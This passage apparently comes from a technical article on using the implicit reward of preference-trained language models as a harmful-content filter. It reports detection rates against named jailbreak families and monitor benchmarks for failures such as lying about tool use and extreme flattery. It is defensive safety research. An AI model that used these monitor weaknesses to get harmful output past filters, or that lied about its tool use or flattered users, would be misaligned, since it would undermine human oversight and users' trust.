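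DPO also worked properly on the same prompts with a different set of responses that came from many models and had human ratings. So preference training doesn't always harm refusals, and Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general chat training. But someone who downloads a policy usually can't tell which kind of pairs its developers used.

Adding safety labels to the pairs doesn't necessarily set the absolute level of the scores. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, describes SafeDPO, a method that swaps the labels of any pair in which the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe. SafeDPO also requires a wider gap between the two implicit rewards when only one response is safe. Its loss still uses only the difference between those rewards, so any offset that depends only on the prompt cancels. Safe RLHF, an older method, trains a separate model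 to score harm.

### Safety training as divergence estimation

A theory of alignment losses appears at first to offer a better basis for a threshold. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, show that many of these losses estimate a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between safe or preferred responses and harmful or less preferred ones. In a follow-up, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, write the general loss as

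`loss  =  − average over safe responses of g(s)  +  average over harmful responses of f*( g(s) )`

Here s is the implicit reward, g is an increasing function, and f* is a function derived from the formula for the chosen divergence. The minimum loss is the negative of the divergence. Haldar and colleagues match KTO to the total variation distance and BCO to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while DPO estimates a different divergence.

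The divergence between safe and harmful responses limits how well any filter can separate them. For the total variation distance, the lowest achievable sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates is 1 minus the distance. If the distance is 0.9, a filter that blocks 1% of safe responses must miss at least 9% of harmful ones. But this limit describes the best possible test averaged over the whole dataset, and it doesn't give the threshold or show that the implicit reward is the best test.

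The follow-up also gives the policy that training should reach:

`pi(y|x)  ∝  pi_ref(y|x) × exp( h(x,y) / beta )`

The function h increases with the ratio of a response's frequency among safe responses to its frequency among harmful ones. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the matching g, h is the logarithm of that ratio. A filter could reasonably put a threshold on h. But turning the right-hand side into probabilities requires dividing by a different normalizer for each prompt, so the implicit reward is h minus another offset that depends on the prompt.

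Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and beta is 1. One answer is four times as common among harmful responses as among safe ones, and the other is four times as common among safe responses as among harmful ones. Then h for the harmful answer is −1.39, however often the reference model gives it. The implicit reward for that answer is −2.14 if the reference model gives the two answers equally often, but −0.92 if it gives the harmful one 90% of the time. A filter with a threshold of −1.5 would block the harmful answer in the first case and pass it in the second.

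The theory's main practical result concerns prompts. Haldar and colleagues find that safety training separates a model's internal states for safe and harmful prompts, and that models with wider separation resist attacks better. They get more separation from datasets that pair a refusal with a compliant answer than from ordinary preference data, which fits what Razin and colleagues found about pairs of two refusals. These findings are a reason to build detectors that use internal states, but they don't show that a log-ratio on the response would work as a safety filter.

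### Log-ratios in detection tests

No published study appears to measure how well the implicit reward of a preference-trained policy detects harmful text at a fixed false-positive rate. The closest tests use log-ratios between other pairs of models.

In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy fine-tuned not to refuse. They expected the copy to give higher probability than the original to text from successful jailbreaks. The test set contained harmful answers that Llama wrote under seven kinds of attack, along with ordinary conversations and harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught by thresholds that flag 1% of harmless examples. The trained classifier in the table is a small neural network that takes Llama's internal states as input.

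| Attack | Log-ratio of the answer | Original model's log-probability of the answer | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 8.2% | 20.5% | 100% |
| GCG | 3.0% | 15.0% | 95.6% |
| PAIR | 6.1% | 1.5% | 83.3% |
| Many-shot | 0% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Multi-turn | 0% | 57.0% | 87.3% |
| Prefill | 5.1% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Other | 10.0% | 20.0% | 66.3% |

The log-ratio missed at least 90% of each of the seven kinds of attack, whereas the classifier missed between none and 34%. On two of the seven, flagging 1% of everything at random would have caught more than the log-ratio did. When computed on the prompt instead of the answer, the log-ratio caught at most 7.7%. Even the original model's log-probability, which needs no second model, did better on six of the seven.

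Li and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned copy poorly approximated how Llama behaves when jailbroken. The limit on self-screening may also have contributed. Because Llama wrote the answers, only a small share of its answers to any prompt can be much more likely under another model.

Log-ratios have done much better at detecting spam. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate messages and flagged any message whose probability under the original model was high relative to its probability under the fine-tuned one. In a second version, they replaced the original model with one fine-tuned on spam. The table shows the share of legitimate messages that each method flags at a threshold that catches 95% of spam. The Llama 2 results are for the 7-billion-parameter models, and RoBERTa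 is a smaller language model trained as an ordinary spam classifier.

| Dataset | Original model against legitimate-message model | Spam model against legitimate-message model | RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | 48.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| SpamAssassin | 29.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Enron | 4.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The log-ratio matched a dedicated classifier once one of its two models had learned what spam looks like. This is expected, because the likelihood ratio is the best possible test between two known distributions. But the reference model in preference training is usually a general assistant that nobody has trained to represent harmful text. Spam messages also have no prompt, so they all share one normalizer and the offset doesn't vary.

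The same paper also tested prompts, with erratic results. Zhang and colleagues took models fine-tuned for one field and tried to detect questions from outside it. Each model answered the question, and the score was the log-ratio of that answer given the question, which has the same form as an implicit reward with its sign reversed. For a mathematics model, the detector correctly scored a question from outside the field above one from inside it between 74% and 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. For a legal model tested on the same three outside datasets, it did so only 39%, 13% and 0.5% of the time.

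The answers came from the fine-tuned model, so their average log-ratio measures how far fine-tuning had moved that model on each kind of question. The legal model had apparently moved further on everyday questions than on legal ones. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same answers without the questions, the figures for both models were between 61% and 99%. These scores may have been steadier because they share a single normalizer, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

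Implicit rewards can also help during training. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) uses two models to find harmful tokens while fine-tuning a third. One is an aligned reference model, and the other was deliberately trained on toxic text, so it has learned from examples of what it should detect. But the scores guide training and don't screen a deployed model's answers.

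### Testing a threshold before relying on it

Anyone who still wants to use an implicit reward as a filter needs to measure its error rate separately for the kinds of prompts on which it is likely to differ, because an overall rate can hide a high rate on one kind. Suppose a test set has 900 harmful answers to prompts on which the reference model is usually safe, and 100 to prompts on which it is usually harmful. If the filter catches 98% of the 900 and 5% of the 100, it catches 89% overall. In use, however, most harmful answers will come from the prompts where the models are weakest. If 90% come from prompts on which the reference model is usually harmful, the same filter catches 14% overall.

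The tester should start with labelled prompts of several kinds, including known jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The tester should then sample the reference model on each prompt, label its answers as safe or harmful, and group the prompts by their share of safe answers. Twenty samples per prompt are enough to separate prompts on which the reference model is nearly always safe from those on which it is safe half the time. They can't separate a safe share of 1% from one in a million, because in both cases all twenty answers will usually be harmful. In the earlier example, harmful answers score −0.540 in one case and −0.002 in the other, so prompts with no safe answer in the first twenty need many more samples.

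The next step is to choose the threshold on one set of responses and leave it fixed. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) set each detector's threshold so that it flags a small fixed share of ordinary safe conversations, then measure how much of each kind of failure it catches. Researchers testing an implicit reward should likewise apply the same threshold to every group of prompts and report the shares of safe answers blocked and harmful answers missed for each group.

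The responses must come from the source that the filter will screen, which can be difficult with a well-trained policy. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that strongly aligned models produce so few harmful outputs that measured detection rates become unstable and sensitive to the choice of threshold. If the filter catches 10 of the 20 harmful answers in a group, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Narrowing that range to about five points either way takes around 400 harmful answers. These would be easier to get from a less strongly aligned model, but the limit on self-screening doesn't apply to another model's text, so the filter could perform far better in the test than in use.

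The implicit reward should be compared with a dedicated safety classifier on the same responses, with both thresholds set to block the same share of safe answers. Classifiers have weaknesses too, especially on failures that their training data didn't include. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on data that left out seven kinds of failure, among them jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about tool use. When these classifiers flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, they caught only 39% of the unfamiliar failures on average. Adding detectors for unusual text raised this to 45%, a bigger gain than using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. An implicit reward could also be useful as an extra signal if it catches harmful answers that the classifier misses.

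The filter needs retesting after every change to the policy or the reference model, even if the safety rules stay the same. Suppose developers train the policy in the earlier table for a second round with the same rewards, using the first policy as the new reference model. On the prompt where the original reference model gave a safe answer once in a million times, the new one does so about 2% of the time. The harmful answer's score falls from −0.002 to −0.616, so a threshold of −0.5 now blocks an answer it used to let through.
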